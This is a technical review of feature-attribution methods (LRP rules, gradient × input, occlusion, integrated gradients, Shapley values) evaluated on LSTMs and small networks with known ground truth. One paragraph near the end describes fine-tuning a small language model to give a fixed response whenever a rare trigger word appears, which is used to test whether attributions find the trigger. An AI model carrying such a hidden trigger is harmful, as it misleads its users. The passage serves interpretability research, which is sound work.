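Random scores would put about 15% (2 parts in 13 or 14) on the two relevant steps. The third measure is the mean squared gap between $R_a+R_b$ and the network's output. A method that gave both relevant steps a score of zero would have a gap equal to the mean squared output, which is 1.17 for addition and 0.042 for subtraction. A gap of 0.05 is therefore small for addition, but for subtraction it is worse than scoring both steps zero.

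Unlike the correlation, the squared gap detects scores that are twice as large as they should be. On subtraction, however, none of the measures can detect a change of baseline, because scores of $n_a-b$ and $-(n_b-b)$ correlate perfectly with the numbers for any constant $b$ and still sum to $n_a-n_b$.

### Dividing relevance between a gate and a signal

The "relevance" that LRP passes back starts as the output value. At a weighted sum, each input receives a share in proportion to its term in the sum, and the bias keeps its own share. An activation function passes the relevance on unchanged. Neither rule covers multiplying a gate by a signal, which an LSTM does three times per step. There is no natural way to divide relevance between the factors of a product, since they matter only jointly, as Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent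 Neural Networks*.

Arras and colleagues compared four rules. In the table, the gate $z_g$ is 0.8 and the signal $z_s$ is 0.5 or −0.5. Each rule divides the relevance $R$, which equals the product of the gate and the signal, 0.4 or −0.4.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate and signal, $z_s=0.5$ | Gate and signal, $z_s=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | R | 0, 0.40 | 0, −0.40 |
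| LRP-prop | R·z_g/(z_g + z_s) | R·z_s/(z_g + z_s) | 0.25, 0.15 | −1.07, 0.67 |
| LRP-abs | R·\|z_g\|/(\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | R·\|z_s\|/(\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | 0.25, 0.15 | −0.25, −0.15 |
| LRP-half | R/2 | R/2 | 0.20, 0.20 | −0.20, −0.20 |

All four rules conserve the total. But when the signal is negative, LRP-prop gives it a positive score for a negative contribution, and both shares are larger than the amount being divided. The shares grow without limit as the signal approaches −0.8.

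The rules also differ in how far back relevance travels. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, work this out for LRP-all in a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on the current input. If the final memory $c_T$ has relevance $R_c$, step $t$ receives

$$R_t=\frac{R_c}{c_T}\Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}f_s\Big)\,i_t\,g_t$$

This is the amount the step adds to the memory, reduced by every later forget gate, so a distractor that adds nothing receives no relevance. LRP-half instead gives each forget gate half of the relevance that reaches it, so after ten steps less than a thousandth is still on the memory path. The rest goes to the gates, which pass part of it to their inputs, including distractors.

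The follow-up justifies LRP-all with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point at which the product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal has to, and the gate keeps its value. In effect, this point is a baseline for the product. For a reference gate $g'$ and a reference signal $s'$, the Shapley value of the product $gs$ is

$$\phi_g=(g-g')\,\frac{s+s'}{2},\qquad \phi_s=(s-s')\,\frac{g+g'}{2}$$

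Setting $g'=g$ and $s'=0$ gives LRP-all, and setting both $g'$ and $s'$ to zero gives LRP-half. Choosing between them is a choice of baseline inside the network, even though LRP has no explicit baseline at the input. A third option is to set $g'$ to 0.5, the value of a sigmoid whose input is zero. In the example with the negative signal, the gate then receives −0.075 and the signal −0.325.

### Contextual decomposition

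*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs. The method splits every memory and output vector into a part $\beta$ that comes only from a chosen word or phrase and a part $\gamma$ that involves anything else. The phrase's score is the final $\beta$ multiplied by the output weights.

To make the split, the method first writes each sigmoid or tanh of a sum as a sum of contributions. For two terms, the first contribution is

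$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

This is the Shapley value of $y_1$ with a baseline of zero. The method then multiplies out the products of gates and signals. It assigns terms that come only from the phrase to $\beta$, and terms that mix the phrase with other inputs to $\gamma$.

The contributions always sum to the tanh output, but they can look odd when a unit saturates. With $y_1=3$ and $y_2=-1$, tanh of the sum is 0.96 and the contributions are 1.36 and −0.40. The first is larger than any value tanh can take. The second is much larger in magnitude than the effect of setting $y_2$ to zero, which would raise the output by only 0.03.

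### Results on addition and subtraction

The table gives averages over the 50 networks for each task, with correlations in percent, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Addition: first number | Second number | Share on the two steps | Subtraction: first number | Second number | Share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Gradient × input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
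| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| LRP-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP-prop | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP-abs | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP-half | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | 99.9 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

On addition, four methods are almost exact, with squared gaps from 0.000002 for LRP-all to 0.0024 for gradient × input. The other three LRP rules have gaps of 1.1 to 1.3, which is no real improvement over scoring every step zero. LRP-prop and LRP-abs also put little more relevance on the right steps than random scores would. LRP-half does better on the second number than on the first, as expected, because it halves the relevance at every step back.

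Arras and colleagues left plain saliency out of the table because it performed poorly. In a network that adds up the top row, as in the weighted sum, saliency is the same for every sequence, so it can't show which steps matter in a given one.

Only gradient × input and LRP-all remain accurate on subtraction, with squared gaps of 0.0006 and 0.0008. This difference is too small to rank them, because their correlations with the first number have standard deviations across networks of 1.6 and 3.5 points. The inaccurate methods vary much more. For contextual decomposition, the standard deviation is 39 points, so its accuracy depends heavily on which solution a network has learned.

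### Why order matters

Addition doesn't depend on order, so the network can give every number in the top row a weight of 1 and sum them. In subtraction, a number such as 0.8 must add to the output if it comes first and subtract from it if it comes second. The network therefore has to store whether a number has already arrived and use that to change how it processes the next one. An LSTM can do this through the recurrent connections to its gates and candidate, so subtraction tests parts of an attribution method that addition may not use.

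Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its linear approximation inaccurate. Its treatment of interactions may be another cause. The minus sign on the second number depends on the first having already arrived, but the method assigns terms that mix the two to $\gamma$, which is not part of the second number's score.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion does poorly because removing a number gives the networks an input unlike their training sequences, which all had two. That cannot be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of occlusion's total score falls on distractors. Setting a distractor to zero changes the output a great deal even though both relevant numbers are still there.

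The zeros are a more likely cause. Every step in the training sequences has exactly one nonzero entry, with a size of at least 0.5. Occlusion creates a step with zeros in both rows, which never occurs in training. The networks may have learned to detect relevant numbers by the zero in the bottom row, because in training every relevant number comes with one and no distractor does. They could then process a blanked distractor as a relevant number.

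The correlation of 99.0 for the first number fits this account. If a network subtracted only numbers that follow another number, blanking $n_a$ would turn $n_b$ into the first number. The output would be $n_b$, and occlusion would score the first step as

$$(n_a-n_b)-n_b=n_a-2n_b$$

whose correlation with $n_a$ is only 45%. A correlation near 100% means that the network still subtracts $n_b$, as if the blank step were a first number with a value of about zero. A typical distractor, such as 0 above 0.75, would be a useful alternative baseline, since it is at least a step that the networks know. On addition the blank does no harm, because a network that sums the top row adds zero for it.

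### The missing methods

Arras and colleagues did not test IG or any Shapley method. They compared only methods that need just the trained model and a single input. This excluded SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one input), which use sampling, optimization or statistics from the training data. IG with a fixed baseline uses none of these, but they left it out because it had done worse than contextual decomposition in tests by Murdoch and colleagues, and worse than LRP-all in a comparison by Nina Poerner and colleagues.

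The first of these results is weak evidence. Murdoch and colleagues compared scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition and 0.72 for IG. They chose a sequence of periods as the IG baseline after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's inventors. Arras and colleagues themselves call this kind of evaluation inadequate, because an LSTM can use word order and the regression can't.

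*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for leaving out IG: it requires a baseline, and without ground truth there is no criterion for choosing one. But the arithmetic tasks do have ground truth, so they would have been good for comparing baselines.

The results of such a test are easy to predict for addition, where IG and the Shapley value with a zero baseline should both give $n_a$ and $n_b$. Subtraction is less straightforward. Take a function that adds the first nonzero number in the top row and subtracts the second. With both numbers present it returns $n_a-n_b$, but with only one it returns that number, whichever it is. The Shapley values are then

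$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[n_a+(n_a-n_b)-n_b\big]=n_a-n_b,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12\big[n_b+(n_a-n_b)-n_a\big]=0$$

The second number gets a score of zero because its positive effect when alone cancels its negative effect when it follows the first. IG gives the expected $n_a$ and $-n_b$ because it shrinks both numbers together, which preserves their order. If the function treated a missing first number as zero, the Shapley values would also be $n_a$ and $-n_b$. A low correlation for a Shapley method on subtraction could therefore come from how the network treats a missing number, even if the scores are correct.

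### Larger networks and informative gates

Arras and colleagues describe the arithmetic test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems. Their test on film reviews shows that results on arithmetic may predict little about results on text. They removed up to three words per sentence, highest score first, from reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly. On a scale where random removal is 0 and removal ranked by occlusion of class probabilities is 100, LRP-all reached 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient × input 66. Yet contextual decomposition had failed the subtraction test, which gradient × input had passed. Deletion tests have their own biases, so this result doesn't establish that contextual decomposition is reliable, but it is a reason not to choose a method on arithmetic alone.

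In the follow-up, Arras and colleagues report that LRP-all becomes less accurate on these arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, though they give no figures. They suspect that larger networks also store the numbers in their gates, where LRP-all assigns no relevance. A network can also do this on addition when all the numbers are positive, because a gate can carry a positive number but not a minus sign. The signed numbers in the original task push the network towards using the candidate. In an extreme case, the one-cell LSTM sketched in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* for the marked problem, the input gate is the number itself, so LRP-all would give the number's entry a score of zero.

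In a second task from the follow-up, an agent moves along a line and collects a moneybag and coins, but only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, to predict the final reward. The network stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate for coins. LRP-all gave the moneybag no relevance, although the coins are worthless without it. LRP-prop and LRP-half both gave it relevance. The candidate in this network is always positive, so LRP-prop avoids the sign error in the table above. The evidence consists of heatmaps for individual sequences, but LRP-all's definition explains its failure, because it assumes that gates only control information and never supply it.

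### Extensions since 2019

The list of follow-up studies in *LRP for LSTM*, the code repository for the signal-take-all rule, runs to 2020 and includes no independent replication of the arithmetic tasks. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly applies the rules to new kinds of network. For example, Arras and colleagues explain that treating attention weights as constants in Transformers is equivalent to LRP-all, while a newer method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts the method from *Beyond Word Importance* to Transformers.

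*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to the arithmetic test. It covers networks that process timed events between the nodes of a graph, such as contacts between people during an epidemic. Earlier methods explained mainly the final stages of these networks and overlooked the recurrent module that stores past events. Xiong and colleagues also pass relevance through that module, and their method outperformed existing ones on synthetic epidemic and social-network data with known explanations. The method builds on a general framework, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), which still offers LRP-all as an example of a rule for products. Its success therefore doesn't settle how to handle a gate that itself carries information.

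Two other papers from 2026 show why conserving the total is not enough. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) examines layers that multiply a vector $x$ by a factor that depends on its length. It combines LRP-half with a rule that returns the factor's relevance to the entries of $x$ in proportion to their squares:

$$R_{x_i}=\tfrac12R_{y_i}+\tfrac12\,\frac{x_i^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\sum_jR_{y_j}$$

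The total relevance is always right, but the way the formula divides it can be wrong. When the factor is 1, the layer changes nothing, so incoming relevance of (1, 0) at $x=(1,1)$ should stay the same, but the formula turns it into (0.75, 0.25).

*MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for an image network that carries a state from step to step, divides the credit for each product among its factors relative to an explicit baseline input. These shares equal the Shapley values for each local product, but not for the network as a whole. The paper describes completeness as an accounting property that does not by itself establish faithfulness, and tests faithfulness separately.

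## LSTMs with weights set by hand

After the subtraction test, the cause of occlusion's errors remained uncertain because nobody knew how the trained LSTMs processed a blank step. Hao avoids this problem by setting the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. The networks solve their tasks perfectly, and anyone can calculate what they do with any input, including the blanks that a baseline creates. Hao tested saliency, gradient × input, occlusion, IG and LRP with an all-zero baseline and found that none reliably gave the expected scores.

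### Three tasks and four networks

| Task | Example | Expected attribution | Contents of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: are there more a's than b's? | aaab is true, ab is false | Similar sizes, opposite signs for a and b | One counter |
| Subsequence: does the string contain ab, bc, cd or dc, with gaps allowed? | acb is true, aaa is false | Nonzero only for symbols in such a subsequence | Seven counters, or a finite-state automaton |
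| Brackets: which closing bracket must come next? | [([] needs ) | Largest for the last unclosed bracket | A stack |

A finite-state automaton is always in one of a fixed list of states, and each symbol it reads moves it to the next state. A stack is a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. The LSTM receives each symbol as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the symbol's entry and 0 elsewhere, so a vector of zeros represents no symbol.

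### One counter

The counting network has a single memory cell. A constant input of 50 holds every gate at almost exactly 1, so the update is

$$c_t=c_{t-1}+\tanh\big(u\,(x_{t,a}-x_{t,b})\big)$$

With $u=0.5$, each a adds $v=\tanh(0.5)\approx0.46$ to the memory and each b subtracts the same amount. On the string aab, the memory goes from 0.46 to 0.92 and back to 0.46. The score for "true" is $\tanh(c_T)$, which is 0.43 for this string, and the score for "false" is always about 0.22. The network therefore outputs "true" exactly when there are more a's than b's.

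These weights determine the scores for "true" on aab:

| Method | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Occlusion | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| IG | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Shapley value | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| LRP | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

Saliency is zero because the gradients for the a entry and the b entry are equal and opposite at every step and cancel when added. Adding their absolute values would give every token the same positive score, which is no more useful. Gradient × input avoids the cancellation because it multiplies the absent symbol's gradient by 0.

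If the string has $d$ more a's than b's, IG assigns $\tanh(dv)/d$ to each a and the negative of that to each b. Under occlusion, a b's score is smaller in magnitude than an a's. Tanh flattens out, so removing a b raises the output less than removing an a lowers it.

LRP works on aab but not on aba, where it gives the three symbols scores of 0, 0 and 0.43. LRP divides relevance in proportion to the counter's contents, and the counter is back at zero after the first two symbols of aba, so no relevance reaches them. Hao found that LRP gives zero scores to every prefix with equal numbers of a's and b's.

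All five methods give zero to every symbol when applied to the score for the "false" class. This is correct because that score is constant. To learn why the network chose "false", a user would have to apply the methods to the difference between the two class scores.

### Seven counters

In the first subsequence network, four counters record how many a's, b's, c's and d's have appeared. Three more count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the listed subsequences. After aaabbc, the seven counters hold 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, each multiplied by $v$. The score for "true" is the sum of the tanh values of the last three counters.

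An a affects this score only through a gate. When a b arrives, the input gate of the fifth counter is

$$i_5=\sigma\big(50\,(2h_1-1)\big)$$

where $h_1$ is the tanh of the a counter. The gate is almost closed if no a has appeared and almost fully open if at least one has. Hao uses $u=0.7$ here, which gives these scores:

| Method | acb | aacb |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.24, 0, 0.31 | 0, 0, 0, 0.31 |
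| Occlusion | 0.53, 0, 0.53 | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.54 |
| IG | 0.49, 0, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.13, 0, 0.27 |
| Shapley value | 0.27, 0, 0.27 | 0.09, 0.09, 0, 0.36 |
| LRP | 0, 0, 0.53 | 0, 0, 0, 0.54 |

Occlusion and gradient × input give the two a's in aacb almost no credit, because either a alone is enough to open the gate. Hao counts this as a failure because both a's belong to a listed subsequence, but removing one a does leave the answer unchanged. IG and the Shapley value give both a's some credit because they also use inputs in which the other a is partly or wholly missing.

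LRP's score of zero for the a in acb is harder to defend, because removing that a changes the answer. Hao uses LRP-all, and the a acts only through a gate, as the moneybag does in the follow-up by Arras and colleagues.

Saliency tends to give higher scores to tokens near the end of the string, whether or not they matter. It sums the gradients for all four symbols at each position, including the three that are absent. In acb, the position of the c gets a score partly because adding a small amount of b there would raise the output.

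### An automaton for the same task

The second subsequence network classifies every string exactly as the first does, but its memory has one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. The forget gate is always closed, so each step erases the memory and writes a new pair made of the current state and the latest symbol. The input gates use the previous pair to determine which new pair can be written.

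Saliency, gradient × input and LRP give a nonzero score only to the last symbol, and only for the predicted class. Earlier symbols affect the output through saturated gates. The gradient through these gates is almost zero, and LRP-all assigns them no relevance.

Occlusion has a different problem because replacing a symbol with a vector of zeros restarts the automaton. The zeros write nothing into the memory, and the network's initial state is also all zeros, so the automaton reads the rest of the string as a new string. In acb, blanking the c leaves only b to read, so the answer changes to "false" and the irrelevant c gets a large score. In abcab, blanking any of the first three symbols still leaves an ab to read, so only the last two symbols get nonzero scores.

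The zero baseline therefore means "no symbol here" in the counter network and "start again" in the automaton network. Deleting a symbol would be a better comparison for this task, because the shorter string is still valid and both networks classify it the same way. Occlusion by deletion would give the c in acb a score of zero in both networks.

IG's heatmaps for the automaton network show no obvious pattern. One possible reason, based on the weights, is that the input gates detect the previous state only if the active unit's output exceeds 0.5, which happens only after about 62% of the path from the zero baseline to the input. Before that point, the network processes every symbol as if it were the first, so it does not simulate the automaton along most of IG's path.

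### A stack

The bracket network stores an opening round bracket as 1 and an opening square bracket as −1. For a stack with room for $k$ items, one unit holds the top item, $k-1$ units hold the rest, $k$ units record the height and one shows whether the stack is empty. The new top item comes from

$$g_k=\tanh\Big(50\,\big(2^k\alpha_t+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}2^{j-1}h_j\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is 1 or −1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. An opening bracket's own term is large enough to outweigh everything else. When a closing bracket arrives, the highest remaining item has the largest power of two, so it determines the sign and becomes the new top.

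The tanh is so saturated that saliency and gradient × input are zero for every string. These zeros are accurate, since a tiny change to a bracket has no effect on the output. IG's heatmaps were also blank, but exact IG scores cannot all be zero. For a single opening round bracket, the LSTM's score for the matching closing bracket is 0.76, and for the baseline it is 0, so IG's scores must sum to 0.76. With room for four items, $g_k$ completes 99% of its rise in the first 0.4% of the path, so a program that evaluates the gradient at 50 evenly spaced points, starting at 2%, misses the rise.

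LRP does best on this network. It highlights the matching bracket when there is one, but it also gives the other unclosed brackets smaller scores that follow the powers of two. Occlusion is inconsistent because some input gates react to an all-zero step as if it were an opening bracket, and some forget gates as if it were a closing one. Replacing a bracket with zeros therefore corrupts the stack instead of just removing an item.

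### Saturation

To study saturation, Hao varied $u$ in the seven-counter network and computed heatmaps for accb. The weights give the following exact scores for the a and the b, since both c's get zero:

| u | Output | Gradient × input: a, b | Exact IG: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.49, 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.00, 0.002 | 0.50, 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.00, 0.000002 | 0.50, 0.27 |
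| 64 | 0.76 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.27 |

Gradient × input heatmaps are blank at $u=8$, but IG heatmaps are still nonzero at $u=64$. The gradient for the b contains the factor $u(1-\tanh^2u)$, which falls from 0.44 at $u=0.7$ to less than 0.000004 at $u=8$.

Hao also uses this experiment to question implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. The networks with $u$ at 8, 16 and 64 have almost identical outputs for every string, yet Hao's IG heatmaps for them were clearly different. (Hao describes all the networks in the experiment as identical classifiers, but one with $u=0.6$ gives accb a "true" score of only 0.15, below its "false" score of about 0.25.)

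IG's exact scores agree to at least five decimal places, so the differences between the three heatmaps can't come from IG itself. The symbols enter this network only as $u$ times the input, so IG's path at $u=64$ first covers the same values as the path at $u=8$, then continues through a region where the output no longer changes.

The likely cause is again the numerical approximation of the integral. At $u=64$, the gate for the b opens about 1% of the way along the path. With 50 points at 2%, 4% and so on, the a gets 0 and the b gets 0.19. These scores sum to 0.19 instead of 0.76, so a completeness check would have revealed the error.

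Exact IG can still differ between networks that agree on every real input. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks that detect groups of atoms in molecules. For one group, they built two networks with identical predictions. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in the first but spread credit to neighbouring atoms in the second, which contained redundant computations. The two networks agree on whole molecules, but IG also depends on how they respond to the fractional atoms along its path.

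In another network, a carbon atom outside the group received more credit than some atoms inside it. Fading that atom in or out on its own never changed the prediction. But when all the atoms were at about 98% of full strength, the network was close to its threshold, and slightly increasing the carbon's strength raised the output. The carbon's exact Shapley value, treating whole atoms as the elements, would be zero because removing it never changes the answer.

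### LRP and the stabilizing constant

LRP has a numerical problem of its own in the counting network. To avoid dividing by zero, Hao's version adds a constant of size 0.001 to each denominator, with the denominator's sign. If $R_c$ is the relevance of the final memory and $\varepsilon_s$ is the constant at step $s$, step $t$ receives

$$R_t=R_c\,\frac{g_t}{c_T+\varepsilon_T}\prod_{s=t}^{T-1}\frac{c_s}{c_s+\varepsilon_s}$$

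LRP gives the expected scores without the constant, because every factor in the product is then 1. Adding the constant makes a factor almost zero when the counter value is near zero, which reduces the scores of all earlier symbols to almost zero.

In a test, Hao lowered the constant input $m$ to the gates. The gates then leak slightly, so the counter doesn't return exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one prefix that had equal numbers of a's and b's.

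| m | Average counter value at "zero" | Accuracy | Strings with blank scores for such prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 7 | −0.00049 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100% | 99.8% |

At the average counter value, one return to zero cuts earlier scores to about a third for $m=7$ and to about a three-hundredth for $m=12$. The networks from $m=7$ upwards all have perfect accuracy on these strings, so differences in how they solve the task can't explain the rise in blank scores.

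### Removing symbols

Hao also ran a deletion test on the two subsequence networks, using 100 random strings that each contained a listed subsequence. A program repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol from each string and recomputed the scores until no listed subsequence remained. The table shows the average percentage of the string deleted, where lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
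|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| IG | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random control | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Every shortened string is a valid input, so the usual objection to deletion does not apply to this test. IG comes close to the best possible result on the counter network but barely beats random on the automaton. The three results of 96.0 occur because each method marks only the last symbol, so the program trims the string from the end until almost nothing is left.

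Occlusion does best on the automaton network even though it highlights irrelevant symbols. A low percentage shows that a method can find symbols whose removal destroys the subsequences, but not that it gives every symbol the right score.

### Errors and answers to other questions

By Hao's count, only gradient × input and IG fully match expectations, and only on the counting task. The mismatches have different causes. Occlusion, saliency and gradient × input correctly measure the effect of replacing an input with a blank or changing it slightly, as their formulas define, but this is different from identifying which symbols belong to the pattern.

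Some of the IG and LRP results are errors. IG's blank heatmaps for the stack violate its completeness property. LRP assigns zeros after a balanced prefix because of a constant meant only to prevent division by zero. It also assigns zero to the a in acb, which is a fault in the rule itself, since the output depends on that symbol.

The remedy depends on this distinction. More integration points or a smaller constant can fix a numerical error. Occlusion on the automaton needs a different baseline. No setting will make saliency show which symbols form a subsequence. Hao's practical warning still applies, because someone with a trained network usually can't tell which kind of memory it uses or how a blank affects it.

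### Whether trained LSTMs work this way

Counters are a realistic choice for a hand-set LSTM because trained LSTMs also learn to count. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found that LSTMs trained to recognize $a^nb^n$ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's) use individual memory cells as counters, though the counting is slightly imprecise. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), six of the eight cells in one trained network acted as separate counters.

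Trained counters are less exact than hand-set ones. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a perfect LSTM for $a^nb^n$ and compared it with networks from 3,360 training configurations. The best trained network had seen strings with up to 21 a's during training. Its counter was imperfect, and it gave correct answers up to 72 a's but failed at 73.

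The hand-built network also needs very large weights to saturate its gates. Lan and colleagues found that a penalty on squared weights was nearly 900 times as large near the hand-built network as near the trained one, so training with that penalty would move away from the perfect solution. Hao also saturates the gates with a large constant, though it is 50 rather than their 127. The blank heatmaps therefore probably exaggerate how often saturation hides a score in a trained LSTM.

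Some saturation does occur in training. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports that the output $h_t$ of LSTMs trained on $a^nb^n$ reaches its limits sooner than counting requires. This keeps the gates stable but leaves the final classifier with little information.

There is less evidence that trained LSTMs learn a stack. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* trained an LSTM on strings with two kinds of bracket. The LSTM failed at the task and seemed to be attempting a complicated counting strategy. Results for the stack network therefore show how an attribution method can go wrong, but give little evidence of how often it does. Results for models built with *Tracr*, which compiles code into Transformer weights, have the same limitation, and the 2023 *Tracr* paper warns that they may not carry over to real models.

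### Colour counting with a known background

Hao's tests used a zero baseline, but other baselines are possible. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a second baseline on an image network with hand-set weights. The images contain patches in four colours on a dark background, RGB (20, 20, 20). The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and picks the most common colour. Pixels of that colour should have positive scores, pixels of the other three colours negative scores, and background pixels zero.

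The network also imitates how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. Any colour other than the four and the background activates extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network. Black, the usual zero baseline, activates these channels even though it looks almost the same as the background.

Zhang and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and set 0.5 as the pass mark. IG and occlusion passed with the true background as the baseline and failed with black, although the two colours differed by only 20 out of 255 in each channel. With the black baseline, IG gave background pixels random positive and negative scores.

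Deep SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not effectively show the direction of a contribution. But they ran it with the black baseline that had made IG fail. When they removed the random channels' effect, Deep SHAP rose from last to first of eight methods on a test that inserts pixels in the order of their scores. The baseline may well be responsible for many of the wrong signs, though this result isn't conclusive because the insertion test also uses black pixels.

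A second network takes a black image with white pixels and outputs the number of white pixels modulo 30. Black is the true background, and IG, Deep SHAP and LRP all had near-perfect precision and recall. But the test checks only the location of the scores. With 100 white pixels the output is 10, so IG must give each white pixel a score of 0.1, while the ground truth is 1. Zhang and colleagues rescale each heatmap before comparing it, which hides this difference.

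### Ground truth that depends on the order of removal

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) paired small networks with hand-set weights with data designed to test one kind of behaviour at a time. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Most of the ground truths come from replacing features with a baseline of zero. The table shows the mean squared error of the attribution scores, first for the hand-set network and then for the trained one.

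| Behaviour | IG | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.001 | 0.000, 0.002 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175, 0.060 | 0.055, 0.068 | 0.470, 0.574 |
| One feature switches another's weight | 0.000, 0.084 | 0.073, 0.074 | 0.128, 0.131 |
| Logical AND | 0.000, 0.044 | 0.010, 0.045 | 0.355, 0.187 |

All three methods are exact on the hand-set weighted sum, as the formulas predict. The results for interacting features depend on how Lee and colleagues define the ground truth. Suppose a feature $x=1$ has a weight of 1 when a switch is off and 3 when it is on. With the switch on, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues remove $x$ first and then the switch, so the ground truth is 3 for $x$ and 0 for the switch. The opposite order would give 1 and 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 2 and 1, which counts as an error on the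 benchmark.

For cancelling features, the ground truth uses the other order. If $x$ would add 1 to the output but a second feature cancels it, the ground truth is 1 for $x$ and −1 for the second feature. The Shapley values are ½ and −½. IG gives both features zero in the hand-set network because the cancellation removes the gradient. The squared error of the exact Shapley values is therefore a quarter of IG's, or 0.044, which is most of the 0.055 in the table.

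Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values with the same baseline, so the gap between 0.470 and 0.055 comes mainly from estimation error. The Kernel SHAP column is therefore a poor measure of how well Shapley values themselves perform.

Zero is not a meaningful baseline for the AND network, because its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Lee and colleagues instead count how many inputs would have to flip to change the output, and divide the change in output equally among those inputs. The reference input for the ground truth therefore depends on whether the answer is true or false.

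Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed response whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. Here the baseline was a blank-space token instead of a zero vector. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one token at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger. Shapley sampling assigned it 67%, Kernel SHAP 14% and IG only 4%. They suggest that IG's straight path is unsuitable for text because nothing meaningful lies between two tokens.

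## Synthetic time series in LSTMs and Transformers

Saturation is not the only cause of blank scores in an LSTM. Hao's counters kept their forget gates at almost exactly 1, but a trained network may have lower ones, and then the gradient for an early step shrinks even if no unit is saturated. Along the cell state, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t}=o_T\odot\big(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\big)\odot\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}f_s$$

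The product of the forget gates over 50 steps is 0.61 if every gate is 0.99, but only $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ if every gate is 0.9. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this effect vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

Their derivation overstates the decay. They approximate the effect of $h_{t-1}$ on $h_t$ as $o_t(1-\tanh^2c_t)f_t$ and multiply these factors over all steps. But the memory passes between steps without going through the output gate, so the output gate and the tanh count only once, at the end. With output gates at 0.5, forget gates at 0.9 and a memory near zero, their product over 50 steps is about $5\times10^{-18}$, while the formula above gives 0.0026.

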